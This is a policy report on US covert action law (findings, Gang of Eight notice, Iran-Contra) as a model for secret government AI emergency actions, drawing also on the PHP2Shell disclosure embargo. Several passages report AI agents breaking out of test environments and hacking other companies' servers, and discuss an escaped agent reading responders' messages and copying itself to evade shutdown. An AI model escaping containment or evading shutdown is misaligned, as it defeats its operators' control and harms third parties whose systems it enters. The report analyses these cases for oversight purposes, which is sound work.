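# Covert action findings and notice to congressional leaders as a model for secret AI emergency action

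## What a presidential finding is and who must be told

A covert action is a US government attempt to influence political, economic or military conditions in another country while hiding its role. Secretly arming a rebel group is the textbook example, and sabotaging a foreign computer network can also be one. Under US law, the president decides whether to take covert action, but must sign a "finding", a written determination that the action is necessary and important, and must tell certain members of Congress. These are ordinarily the members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. In the most sensitive cases, they are eight congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight.

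Congress built this arrangement with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in mind. It did so gradually between 1974 and 2014, mostly after something had gone wrong. More recently, lawyers and policy researchers have used it as a model for artificial intelligence. It lets a president act secretly within hours, while ensuring that there is a signed document and that a few people outside the executive branch know about the action.

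### What the finding must contain

Section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, contains the rules. An activity counts as covert action if the government wants to influence conditions abroad and intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Only the role has to be hidden, so a warehouse fire that a whole city can see may be a covert action if the government intends to conceal who set it. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) reserves the word "clandestine" for operations in which the activity itself is also secret.

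The definition excludes several kinds of work that can look like covert action: spying mainly to collect intelligence, traditional counterintelligence, traditional diplomacy and military activity, traditional law enforcement by US agencies, and routine support for any of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action* (2006) reports that when the press described the Pentagon's growing secret counterterrorism work after the September 11 attacks, defense officials answered that none of it met the definition. On that reading, none of it needed a finding or notice to the intelligence committees. The word "abroad" in the definition is an even bigger obstacle to applying it to an AI company in California.

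If an activity meets the definition, the president must determine that it is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. The finding that records this determination must meet five conditions.

A finding must be in writing. If the country has to act at once and there is no time to draft one, the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision in writing at that moment, and the president then has 48 hours to turn that record into a proper finding. Apart from that grace period, a finding cannot authorize something that agencies have already done.

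The finding must also list each department, agency or other government entity that will pay for the action or take a significant part in it. The president must state whether a third party beyond the government's control, such as a foreign intelligence service or a private firm with no government contract, will help fund the action or carry it out, but need not name that party. A finding may not authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a federal statute, though this condition does not mention international law.

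Related provisions make the finding more than a record of the president's decision. No agency may spend money on a covert action before the president issues a finding. No covert action may aim to influence political processes, public opinion, policies or media inside the United States. The president must also keep a written plan for responding to a leak of each type of activity in a covert action.

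### Three routes to Congress

Agencies that take part in covert action must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", including about failures, and must give either committee the material it requests, including the legal basis for the action. These duties are qualified by the need to protect sensitive sources and methods. The president must also report each finding, and can do so in three ways.

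| Route | Who learns of the finding | When | What the president must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice | Both intelligence committees | As soon as possible after approval, and before the action begins | Nothing further |
| Limited notice | The Gang of Eight | Before the action begins | Written reasons for limiting access |
| Delayed notice | Both intelligence committees | After the action begins, "in a timely fashion" | Reasons for giving no prior notice |

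The Gang of Eight consists of the Speaker and the minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president may add other congressional leaders. The president may limit notice to this group only after determining that doing so is essential to meet "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". However notice is given, the chair of each intelligence committee receives a copy of the finding signed by the president.

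A president who gives Congress no prior notice must inform the committees afterwards "in a timely fashion", and the text offers no option of telling only the eight leaders at that stage. *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 Congressional Research Service report, also infers that a president who skips prior notice appears to lose the option of telling only the leaders. Presidents and Congress have never agreed on how long "a timely fashion" can last.

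Limited notice has a time limit, though a weak one. Within 180 days of giving reasons for restricting access, the president must either give every member of the intelligence committees access to the finding or submit a new statement of why access must stay restricted. The new statement goes to the same eight leaders and starts another 180-day period. The statute does not limit the number of renewals.

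If a president approves an operation orally at noon on March 1 and it starts that evening, the written finding is due by noon on March 3. If the president also gives the eight leaders notice and reasons on March 1, the next deadline is August 28, and a new letter to the same eight people moves it to late February. If the president tells no one in Congress on March 1, the law sets no fixed date for telling them.

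The statute sets two time limits, 48 hours for paperwork inside the executive branch and 180 days for reviewing a restriction, and neither is a deadline for telling Congress about a new covert action. Published accounts often get the law wrong, and the four errors below all make it seem stricter than it is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its lead in AI, treats the 48 hours as the time limit for notifying the committees. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues 2026) models a 72-hour notice rule for autonomous cyber operations on section 3093, and states that the full committees must learn everything within a bounded period after limited notice, though the statute sets no such period. Even the Congressional Research Service has made mistakes, applying the "timely fashion"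 duty to limited notice in 2023 and stating in a 2013 report that the renewed statement of reasons goes to all committee members.

By law, the president must tell committee members outside the eight that a restricted finding exists and give them a general description of it, "consistent with the reasons for not yet fully informing" them. A president with strong reasons can presumably keep that description very short. The president must also record which members received the finding and on what date.

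The president must report significant changes to a running covert action, and significant new undertakings within it, in writing and by the same routes as the original finding. To decide what is significant, the president must consider, among other things, whether the new step carries a serious risk to life, needs wider authority, costs a great deal, or would badly damage relations with another country if it leaked. Officials usually call the document that changes or extends a finding a memorandum of notification.

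### How Congress built the system

The finding dates from the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974. The amendment required presidents to justify every covert operation with a finding and to give the finding to eight congressional committees (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019, *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate*). In 1975, special investigations led by Frank Church in the Senate and Otis Pike in the House examined the conduct of the intelligence agencies and recommended formal oversight. The Senate set up its permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

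The practice of notifying only a few members of Congress grew out of a failed rescue mission. In April 1980 President Jimmy Carter sent a mission to free the American hostages in Iran without telling the intelligence committees in advance. Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, briefed them afterwards. Carter's administration had also withheld news of an earlier operation that brought six other Americans out of Iran. Most committee members reportedly understood the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took the silence as distrust. According to the Congressional Research Service, Bayh suggested that future presidents could tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

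Later that year Congress adopted the idea in the Intelligence Oversight Act, which also reduced the number of committees receiving ordinary notices from eight to two. Its drafters had begun with a 263-page charter for the intelligence agencies and ended with ten pages. The Act gave Congress a right to notice but no power to veto. The Senate passed it 89 to 1. William Proxmire, who cast the only vote against it, objected that its reporting provision was a loophole that "really ends any kind of effective reporting requirement".

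The sponsors expected limited notice to be temporary. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said that the full committees would learn of an operation when the eight leaders judged the time right, under procedures the committees would write. Congress did not write that understanding into the statute. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of 2013, the committees' rules still appeared to contain no such procedures, and participants said that any procedures that did exist had come from the executive branch.

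The 1980 law worked poorly during the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials under President Ronald Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the money to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. In November 1985 the CIA arranged air transport for one of the arms shipments. Days later its deputy director, John McMahon, discovered that no finding covered it and ordered staff to prepare one to justify the shipment retroactively. Reagan approved a final version on January 17, 1986. According to Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, the White House kept it from Congress, and it came to light only after the scandal broke that November.

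Congress responded in August 1991 with the law that is now section 3093. Its ban on retroactive findings and its rule that every finding be in writing address almost exactly the problems McMahon had run into. Members had also fought for a fixed deadline for notice, but lost. In the report that accompanied the law, House and Senate negotiators wrote that presidents should use limited notice only for actions of "extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life", and that they expected the executive branch to restrict knowledge just as tightly among its own staff. Neither expectation appears in the operative text, which has only the broader phrase about vital interests.

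In 2009 the House intelligence committee proposed a bill that would have removed the Gang of Eight provision, and with it the president's power to restrict notice, and let each committee write its own procedures for restricted briefings. President Obama's advisers said they would recommend a veto, and the House accepted a milder Senate version that became law in 2010. That law added most of the requirements described above: notice in writing, written reasons for limiting it, the 180-day review, the general description for other committee members, the list of factors that make a change significant, and the committees' explicit right to ask for the legal basis. It improved the record of restricted notices but left the decision to restrict them with the president. In 2014 Congress added the duty to plan for leaks.

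### What a secret AI emergency action would be

In this report, a secret AI emergency action is one in which the government seizes, stops, restricts, disables or takes over AI infrastructure and hides this from the public at the time. AI infrastructure means data centers, chips, networks, the companies that run them, and stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run).

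In one scenario, US intelligence learns that a criminal group abroad has stolen the weights of an American model and is using them to attack hospitals. The president orders the CIA to disable the foreign data center running the model and make the failure look accidental. This is covert action in the usual sense, though the kind of target is new.

In another, the government orders an American company to shut down a model because officials believe it can break into other systems, and forbids the company to tell its customers why. A House bill sponsored in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would cover part of this. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models the government considers too dangerous. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that the companies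 would have to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. To make such a shutdown secret, the government would only need to add a gag order.

Federal agents might also secretly take custody of a company's model weights because they suspect a foreign spy inside the firm is about to copy them. The threat is foreign, but the property, the employees and the agents are all in the United States.

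The government already conducts some of its AI policy out of public view. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had not released the voluntary framework for testing advanced models that it completed in August. Neither is a seizure or a forced shutdown, but both make it easier to believe that an emergency order would also start out secret.

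### Why people look to covert action law

The most direct proposal is Ashley Deeks's *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023). Deeks is a law professor at the University of Virginia who worked as a lawyer at the National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. The paper suggests that the president sign an "AI Determination" before the government uses a high-risk AI tool. The document would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and state that its use is lawful, is necessary to promote national security, and has benefits that outweigh the risks. Congressional committees would learn of the determination within a short time, and later of any significant failures or changes. If a presidential signature proved too slow or burdensome, cabinet officers could sign instead.

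Deeks favors the model because of how the procedure affects a decision before anyone in Congress reacts to it. A president who must sign the finding cannot later blame a subordinate. Having to attest that the action is necessary pushes officials to compare it with the alternatives. Several administrations have had a group of lawyers from different agencies review drafts, and Deeks expects that an AI statute would produce a similar group. Then a few outsiders can ask whether the secrecy is worth it and what happens if it fails. Deeks still recommended covert action law as a model in a March 2026 lecture. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) records one political reason, which is that people can agree on a procedure more easily than on what the government may and may not do with AI.

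There are also few other models. Malik and colleagues compared six national oversight bodies and concluded that at most one, the pair of US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive a report on a particular operation that was about to begin or under way.

None of these proposals fully covers the cases above. Deeks, and Malik and colleagues, write about AI that the government itself uses, as a weapon or for analysis. In a secret AI emergency action, the government acts *against* AI, which in the domestic cases belongs to a private company. The company has property, customers and lawyers, and it will usually know that something has happened to it. Foreign targets of covert action, by contrast, seldom have access to American courts.

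In one respect, the notice model suits emergency action better than everyday government use of AI. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book on the subject, Patel (2025) pointed out that notice rules presuppose separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield command may run around the clock. It is then unclear what the president would report, and when. This is a serious difficulty for a law about everyday use, but a smaller one for a raid on a data center or an order to shut down a model, which happens on a particular day and which a lawyer can describe in a page. An order to run a model at reduced capacity for months falls in between, and Congress would have to rely mostly on the duty to report significant changes. Patel also asked whether members of Congress and their staff have the expertise to evaluate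 what the executive tells them about an AI system, and that doubt applies fully to emergency action.

A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, goes beyond notice and proposes that Congress designate certain high-risk areas of government as "Protected Use Cases," in which the executive branch would need affirmative approval from Congress before deploying AI. Advance approval is at least workable for a system that an agency plans to install next year. But Congress could hardly debate and vote on a shutdown order in the few hours before it takes effect, and a public debate would reveal whatever the order was supposed to conceal.

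## Deciding whether an AI emergency response needs secrecy

An official who wants to act secretly against an AI company or model should be able to say exactly what must stay hidden, from whom, and until what event. People who fix security flaws in software already follow a rule of this form, called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maintainers privately, and everyone who knows keeps quiet so that attackers don't learn the details while the maintainers write a fix. Under The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), the details "stay private until a fixed version exists and users can protect themselves".

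A government that wants to keep an emergency response secret should have to specify what must stay hidden, from whom, and until what event. "The operation" is too broad an answer to the first question, because the existence of an action, the reason for it, its technical details and the government's part in it are separate facts, and often only one of them is dangerous to reveal. For the second, the government should identify someone who could do harm with the information and does not already have it. The event should be one that an outsider could later check, such as an arrest or the release of a patch, because a condition like "when the situation is stable" would let officials keep the secret as long as they liked.

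| Case | What to hide | From whom | Until | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model has found an unpatched flaw in widely used software | Which software, and how the flaw works | Attackers | A fix is available | Passes, often for weeks |
| Thieves are copying model weights | That anyone has noticed, and the plan to stop them | The thieves | The copying stops or finishes | Passes for hours or days |
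| An AI agent is running outside its operator's control | The steps planned against it | The agent and anyone helping it | The operator has isolated every known copy | Passes for hours or days |
| The United States sabotages a foreign AI project | The plan, and later the US role | The target government | The operation is over (plan); no clear event (US role) | The plan passes; the US role passes only with a fixed review date |
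| Officials fear panic or embarrassment | The bad news itself | The public | No event | Fails |

### Software flaws and the PHP patches

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. On August 11, 2026, a researcher at Calif, a security firm auditing PHP, reported a flaw that let a stranger run code on other people's web servers. If a request ran out of memory at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-built data behind and later treat it as valid. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported further ways to exploit it on August 24.

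The maintainers and their partners kept the details private for ten weeks. Alexandre Daubois, a member of PHP's security team, explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (2026) that they needed much of that time because the fix touched 390 files. They planned to give the fix to large web hosts and software distributors in advance and to everyone else on Thursday, October 22.

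At around 15:00 UTC on the Tuesday, the identification numbers of the two flaws began circulating online, along with screenshots of an attack tool. Calif had also published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies spread after it deleted the original. The foundation could not release the fix immediately because it was still packaging it. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that early on Wednesday the software distributor Chainguard published its advance copy of the fix. Attackers could then study the fix before most PHP users could install it. The official release followed at 14:00 UTC that day, about 23 hours after the leak and a day ahead of schedule.

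The leak did less damage than many people had feared. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday. GreyNoise, a firm that uses decoy servers to watch attackers, counted more than 209,000 attempts to exploit the flaws by October 28 in its running log, *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), but only two successes, both on that day. SC Media UK's headline, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, fairly summarizes the first week. But Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and targets in four countries.

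The leak may not have caused those breaches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first known attack attempt came on October 17, three days before the leak. After the fix was released, anyone could study it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that the embargo had largely worked, but that the defenders had also been lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Whittaker added that some skilled attackers must have stolen the details or found them independently.

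The October 17 attempt matters for any rule modeled on coordinated disclosure, because hiding a fix protects nobody once attackers know about the flaw. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release on roughly this ground, citing reports of attacks. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up and that the decision was wrong. Lorenc's principle seems sound even if the evidence of attacks was weak that morning, but Chainguard's release protected its own customers and exposed other companies' customers. A better rule would end the secrecy for all users at once, either when the fix is ready or when there is good evidence that attackers already know about the flaw.

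Now suppose the government learns that a publicly available model can find such a flaw, and orders the company to restrict the model until a patch is out. The method has to stay secret, and so does the name of the vulnerable software, because attackers who knew it would know where to look. But the restriction doesn't have to be secret, because attackers would learn very little if the company announced that it had limited the model for security reasons at the government's request.

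Even the narrow secret may not last long. Three organizations reported the PHP problem within two weeks of each other. All three were friendly and deliberately examining PHP, so their timing is an imperfect guide to how quickly an attacker would have found it. But officials who stop one model from revealing a flaw should assume that someone will find it with another model.

### Encryption discoveries with no end date

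US and British officials handled another set of discoveries that autumn differently. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had privately told the government of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he would not name the algorithms and that he referred questions about who had made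 the discovery, and why the details were secret, to the NSA.

The officials were right to tell the public that there was a threat and what to do about it, while withholding the details that would help an attacker. They also had a plausible adversary in mind, since Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security" and beyond the reach of criminals.

They named no event that would end the secrecy. The natural point to end it is when the affected encryption has been replaced, which could take years. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to move to new encryption by the end of 2030, and US agencies have until 2035 to finish. Several companies had disclosed discoveries, so hostile governments with capable models may well find the same thing before the replacement is complete. A secret like this needs a review date and a rule for what officials will publish if someone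 else makes the discovery.

Saying too little also caused confusion. Two days before the US warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Hurrying to adopt those standards was the right response if the warning was about older encryption, but might have been a mistake if it was about Anthropic's attack. The NSA's guidance offered a clue by leaving the lattice-based standards unchanged, but readers who missed it had to wait a day for Whitehouse to explain that the two discoveries were unrelated, a fact that was of almost no use to attackers.

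### Thefts and escaped agents

While someone is copying a model's weights, the thief must not learn that anyone has noticed, because they may then hurry, switch to another route or destroy evidence. This reason for secrecy lasts about as long as the copying. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte, which takes about 22 hours to send at 100 megabits per second and about two hours at a gigabit per second. An insider who removes the file in small pieces could take weeks, and investigators could then justify a longer silence, but only about the investigation.

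Once thieves have a complete copy of an AI model, hiding the theft from them is pointless. Investigators may still want to conceal which suspects they are following. Hospitals, banks and other targets that the thieves might attack with the model have a strong claim to be told about the theft.

An AI agent outside its operator's control is an unusual case because it may be able to read about the response. If it can browse the web, a news report listing the servers that engineers will disconnect at 6 p.m. could help it copy itself elsewhere before then. The list of servers and the timing therefore have to stay secret. Keeping them out of the news may matter less than keeping them off the operator's network, since an agent that has broken into that network could be reading the engineers' chat messages and email. The responders would need to talk in person or on equipment the agent has never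 been able to reach.

Incidents of this kind have already happened. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its GPT-5.6 model had found an unknown flaw during an internal security test, broken out of its test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has also disclosed that its agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, Reuters reported in December 2026. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the political consequences of OpenAI's disclosure. Within days, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had arranged to meet OpenAI's chief executive, and the House "kill switch" bill appeared the same week.

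OpenAI announced the escape after it was over. The announcement is evidence that a company can describe an escape afterwards without causing a security disaster, but it is poor evidence about what would happen if a company spoke up while an agent was still loose. Under the ordinary disclosure rule, details of the flaw the agent used should stay private until a fix exists, but that is no reason to hide the escape itself. Hugging Face needed to know about it immediately, as did any other company whose systems the agent might have entered.

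If the agent is still running after several days, disclosure starts to make more sense than secrecy. The responders have failed to contain it on their own, and help from thousands of network administrators who know what to look for is probably worth more than surprise.

### Sabotage abroad

A plan to sabotage a foreign AI project clearly meets the test for secrecy before it is carried out, whatever its legal status, because a warned target could disconnect or move its machines. Afterwards, the target usually knows that something has gone wrong, and only the saboteur's identity remains secret.

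The usual argument for keeping the United States' role secret is that a government is under less pressure to retaliate if it can pretend not to know who attacked it. This argument is serious, but the danger of retaliation has no clear end date, so officials could use it forever. An authorization could therefore set a date on which someone must show that exposure would still do harm. That would be harder to show if the target had already publicly accused the United States, although officials could still argue that a confession is more provocative than a suspicion.

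If sabotage depends on an unpatched software flaw, the government also has to leave that flaw unfixed everywhere, including in American data centers that run the same software.

### Panic and embarrassment

Fear of panic does not justify secrecy under this test. It would mean withholding information from the people the government is supposed to protect, and no event would mark when they are calm enough to be told.

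The PHP leak caused widespread panic and is the best recent evidence on how people act in one. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the episode was a real emergency or mass hysteria. Daubois, who was on the security team, answers that people were right about how bad the flaw was but wrong about most of what to do. The most repeated advice was to switch off a setting, which helped only against the other, less prominent flaw. None of the write-ups Daubois read mentioned the temporary defense that PHP's own advisory listed first. People acted on bad instructions because the good ones were still under embargo. If officials expect panic, they should prepare accurate instructions and publish them early.

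The argument for secrecy is stronger when panic would itself cause the damage people fear, as when a rumor about a bank leads depositors to empty it. An announcement that criminals could read bank traffic might do the same. That risk could justify a short delay while officials and banks prepare a joint statement, and the secrecy would end when they release it. Whitehouse was even more open in December, confirming the discovery and telling people in the same briefing not to worry about their bank accounts.

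Embarrassment does not justify even a short delay. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009 to govern classified information, forbade officials to classify information to conceal error or prevent embarrassment. The motive is hard to detect, because an official who wants to hide a mistake will describe the secret as sensitive. Asking officials to name an adversary and an event that would end the need for secrecy makes such mistakes harder to hide, since a purely embarrassing fact usually has neither.

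### What secrecy costs

While a response is secret, people outside it cannot protect themselves. PHP gave public advance notice of its release only on October 20, the day of the leak. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell that it had worked. They could have done much of this a week earlier if someone had told them only that an urgent update was coming. That would have been a risk for the maintainers, since such a notice also invites attackers to start looking.

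Some operators never benefit from silence. Greig cites an estimate by the security firm Cisco Talos that about half of vulnerable PHP systems may never receive a patch, partly because PHP no longer supports their versions. Operators of those systems need to know about the danger so that they can disconnect or replace their machines, and withholding a warning until a fix is ready leaves them less time to do so.

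Mistakes also last longer inside a small group. A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory problem in 2024, but the security team worked by consensus, could not agree on a fix and had no proof that the problem was exploitable, so work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls this a "structural failure" and blames the team's decision process and understaffing. Secrecy did not cause the delay, but it meant that nobody outside knew enough to press for a fix. Similarly, if officials ordered a secret AI shutdown because they had misjudged what the model could do, the researchers best able to correct them would not know about the decision.

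Some things are also hard to hide. The PHP group kept a technical detail quiet among several companies for ten weeks, which is impressive. But outsiders couldn't see it, and it still came out two days early through carelessness and impatience. According to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, one person who helped spread the news had never heard of any restriction.

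A large data center shutdown is visible from the first minute. Customers' requests fail, engineers see thousands of machines stop, and the electric utility sees demand drop. The government could at most hide the reason, and the company would then have to refuse to explain the shutdown or give a false explanation, such as a cooling fault that its own engineers would know had not happened. Officials who plan such a shutdown would do better to assume that the public will know about it within the hour, and to decide in advance which details they need to protect.

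### Secrecy from the public and secrecy from Congress

Officials often give a good reason for keeping something from the public and then use the same reason to justify keeping it from legislators. But "from whom" in the test needs a separate answer for each audience. Senators and the eight congressional leaders are not the people copying the weights or attacking a web server, so the reason can apply to them only if telling them makes the thief, the attacker or the foreign government more likely to find out.

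Telling congressional leaders might cause a leak. Each extra person adds risk, and politicians have reasons to leak that engineers lack, such as opposition to the policy. But people keeping a secret already accept this kind of risk when they need someone's help. The PHP maintainers shared their secret with AI companies, security firms and distributors, some of which compete with one another. The NSA told its British partner about the encryption discovery through classified channels, and Whitehouse then confirmed this to journalists. If a foreign government can safely know a secret, the risk of a leak is by itself a weak argument against telling a handful of American legislators who already receive classified briefings.

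The argument for secrecy is even weaker when the target is an American company. Even under a gag order, the company's executives, its lawyers and perhaps hundreds of technical staff would know about a forced shutdown. Similarly, in Iran-Contra, the Iranians buying the weapons knew about the sales while Congress did not.

Telling Congress might seem most dangerous when an AI agent has escaped, because the agent could be reading congressional email. Officials can solve this by briefing the members in person, in a room without networked devices, and keeping the plan on paper.

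## Checking which law applies: foreign targets and domestic AI companies

Whether anyone in Congress has a right to such a briefing depends on which law covers the action. If the CIA secretly uses software to disable a data center in another country, section 3093 applies and the president must sign a finding. If the military does the same thing, the president probably doesn't need to sign one. If the Commerce Department privately orders a company in California to withdraw a model, section 3093 almost certainly doesn't apply, and the department may not have to tell Congress anything. In June 2026, an order from the department led such a company to withdraw a model.

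### Sabotaging a data center abroad

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country racing to dominate AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its projects, and that this threat can deter the race. They discuss methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers.

Suppose the United States adopted this strategy and wanted to sabotage a training run at a foreign lab. The threat would have to be public to deter anyone, but a president could announce the policy and still deny causing a particular failure. If the CIA carried out a deniable attack, the president would need a finding first.

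The military has more freedom to act because the definition of covert action excludes "traditional military activities". No statute defines that phrase, but the Congressional Research Service relies on a description that House and Senate negotiators wrote in 1991. It covers activities that a US military commander directs, that relate to current or expected hostilities, and that belong to an operation in which the US role is apparent or will be acknowledged. The military can keep individual steps secret if the operation as a whole is not. Deniable sabotage of a foreign lab in peacetime doesn't fit this description because it isn't part of a larger, acknowledged operation.

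In 2018 Congress made an exception for clandestine military operations in cyberspace, classifying them as traditional military activities under section 394 of Title 10, the part of the U.S. Code that governs the armed forces. The lawmakers who negotiated the change complained that doubts about whether such operations needed a finding had limited the Pentagon to attacks it could carry out openly. They wrote that the executive branch had "squandered years" debating the question.

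Section 394's conditions are easy to meet. Either the president or the secretary of defense can authorize the operation, so the president doesn't have to sign anything. One permitted purpose is to deter or defend against attacks and malicious cyber activity aimed at the United States. Stopping a foreign lab from finishing a model built for hacking would fit that purpose fairly well. Preserving an American lead in AI would not fit it, but another permitted purpose is to carry out part of an approved military plan, and the secretary could write the sabotage into one. Congress also affirmed that the military may conduct such operations where there are no hostilities.

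The Pentagon must then notify different committees. Section 395 gives the secretary of defense 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation" to send written notice to the defense committees, meaning the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers. This is a fixed deadline, which section 3093 lacks, but the notice comes after the operation, too late for an objection to stop it.

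Section 395 also has gaps. It covers operations with a medium or high impact against a foreign country or terrorist organization, including a country's armed forces and proxies. A criminal gang that has stolen model weights is neither, and lawyers could argue about whether a private lab qualifies. Section 396 requires notice within 48 hours when the military uses a cyber weapon approved under international law, and that would cover some of these cases. Otherwise the defense committees would learn of the attack at a quarterly briefing, perhaps more than three months later.

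Section 394 applies only in cyberspace. If a US officer secretly recruited a technician to damage the lab's cooling system, this would count as more than routine support for a military operation under the Senate intelligence committee's 1990 explanation of the law, so the president would need a finding. Scouting the building beforehand might not require one, because the Pentagon can call this preparation for a possible operation. A 2009 House report criticized the Pentagon for using that label for activities with only the faintest connection to a "theoretical, distant military operation".

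An openly acknowledged missile strike isn't covert action. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 would instead require a report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. The Justice Department's *Executive Power with Regard to the Libyan Situation* (1981) observed that earlier reports of this kind were no more than a page or two long.

| Method | Finding needed? | Who in Congress learns, and when |
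|---|---|---|
| The CIA hacks the lab and hides the US role | Yes | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight, normally before |
| The military hacks the lab under section 394 | No | Defense committees, within 48 hours after or at a quarterly briefing |
| A recruited technician damages the lab | Yes, even if the military runs the operation | Intelligence committees or Gang of Eight, normally before |
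| The military strikes the lab openly | No | Congress, within 48 hours after |

The first two rows could describe the same code running on the same machines. An administration that expects resistance from the intelligence committees can assign the operation to US Cyber Command, the military's hacking organization. A few legislators sit on both an intelligence committee and a defense committee, so the intelligence committees are less likely to know nothing about it. Even so, the Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress examine whether the intelligence committees are told enough about these operations.

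### Why a domestic order falls outside the statute

The legal definition of covert action covers only efforts to influence conditions abroad. Shutting down an American AI model to protect American hospitals is meant to change conditions at home, so it falls outside that definition.

A reasonable counter-argument is that "abroad" in the U.S. Code describes the conditions the government wants to influence, not where its officials act. Suppose the government secretly gets an American company to weaken the model it supplies to a foreign defense ministry. All the work happens in California, but this still looks like covert action because the purpose is to affect another country's military while hiding the US role.

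The argument is weaker when the foreign effect is indirect. If agents seize an American company's model weights to keep a rival government from stealing them, the seizure affects that government's future capabilities, but so would better locks on the company's server room. If every domestic security measure that helped or harmed someone abroad counted as an attempt to influence conditions abroad, that phrase would exclude almost nothing. Where officials suspect a spy inside the company, the seizure may also be traditional counterintelligence, which the definition excludes separately.

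The law enforcement exclusion removes more cases. FBI agents who seize servers under a warrant are doing traditional police work, even if the suspects are foreign. Running a company's model at reduced speed for six months is harder to describe that way, since police have no tradition of doing it. The statute doesn't define "traditional" here either. But the exclusion matters only if the action meets the "abroad" requirement.

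Section 3093(f) bars covert action aimed at American politics or public opinion. An order to stop a dangerous model normally has a different aim, but a cover story for the shutdown might violate the rule. If officials make a company blame the outage on a cooling fault, they intend Americans to believe something false, although government lawyers would presumably answer that the purpose is security and the false belief is only a means. Using covert action to silence a company's criticism of the president would clearly violate the rule.

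The prohibition applies only to covert action, so it would not cover a secret domestic order if that order fell outside the definition of covert action.

Even if the counter-argument succeeds, the president gains no new power over the company. A finding can't authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute, and the CIA has no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers. The president would still need another law allowing the seizure or shutdown, and would also have to notify Congress. An administration therefore has little reason to call a domestic order covert action. Members of Congress have more reason to do so, but they may not know the order exists.

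### What an intelligence agency would still have to report

Some of this gap closes if an intelligence agency takes part. Section 3092 of Title 50 requires intelligence agencies to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities other than covert action, including significant ones they expect to undertake. This rule could apply if the NSA secretly copied a company's model to study it, even if the company was American.

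The duty is looser than the one for covert action. The president does not have to sign a finding, and the intelligence community's own directive lets each agency decide which of its activities are significant enough to report. The agency then generally has 14 days after that decision to send written notice. The directive's examples include significant activities that the president or the National Security Council specifically ordered, so an emergency operation against an AI company should qualify. By custom, agencies sometimes brief only the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

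Section 3092 wouldn't cover an export order from the Commerce Department. The department is not part of the intelligence community, and requiring a company to get a license is regulation. If the NSA had supplied the assessment behind the order, the intelligence committees might be entitled to hear about the assessment, but not necessarily about the order.

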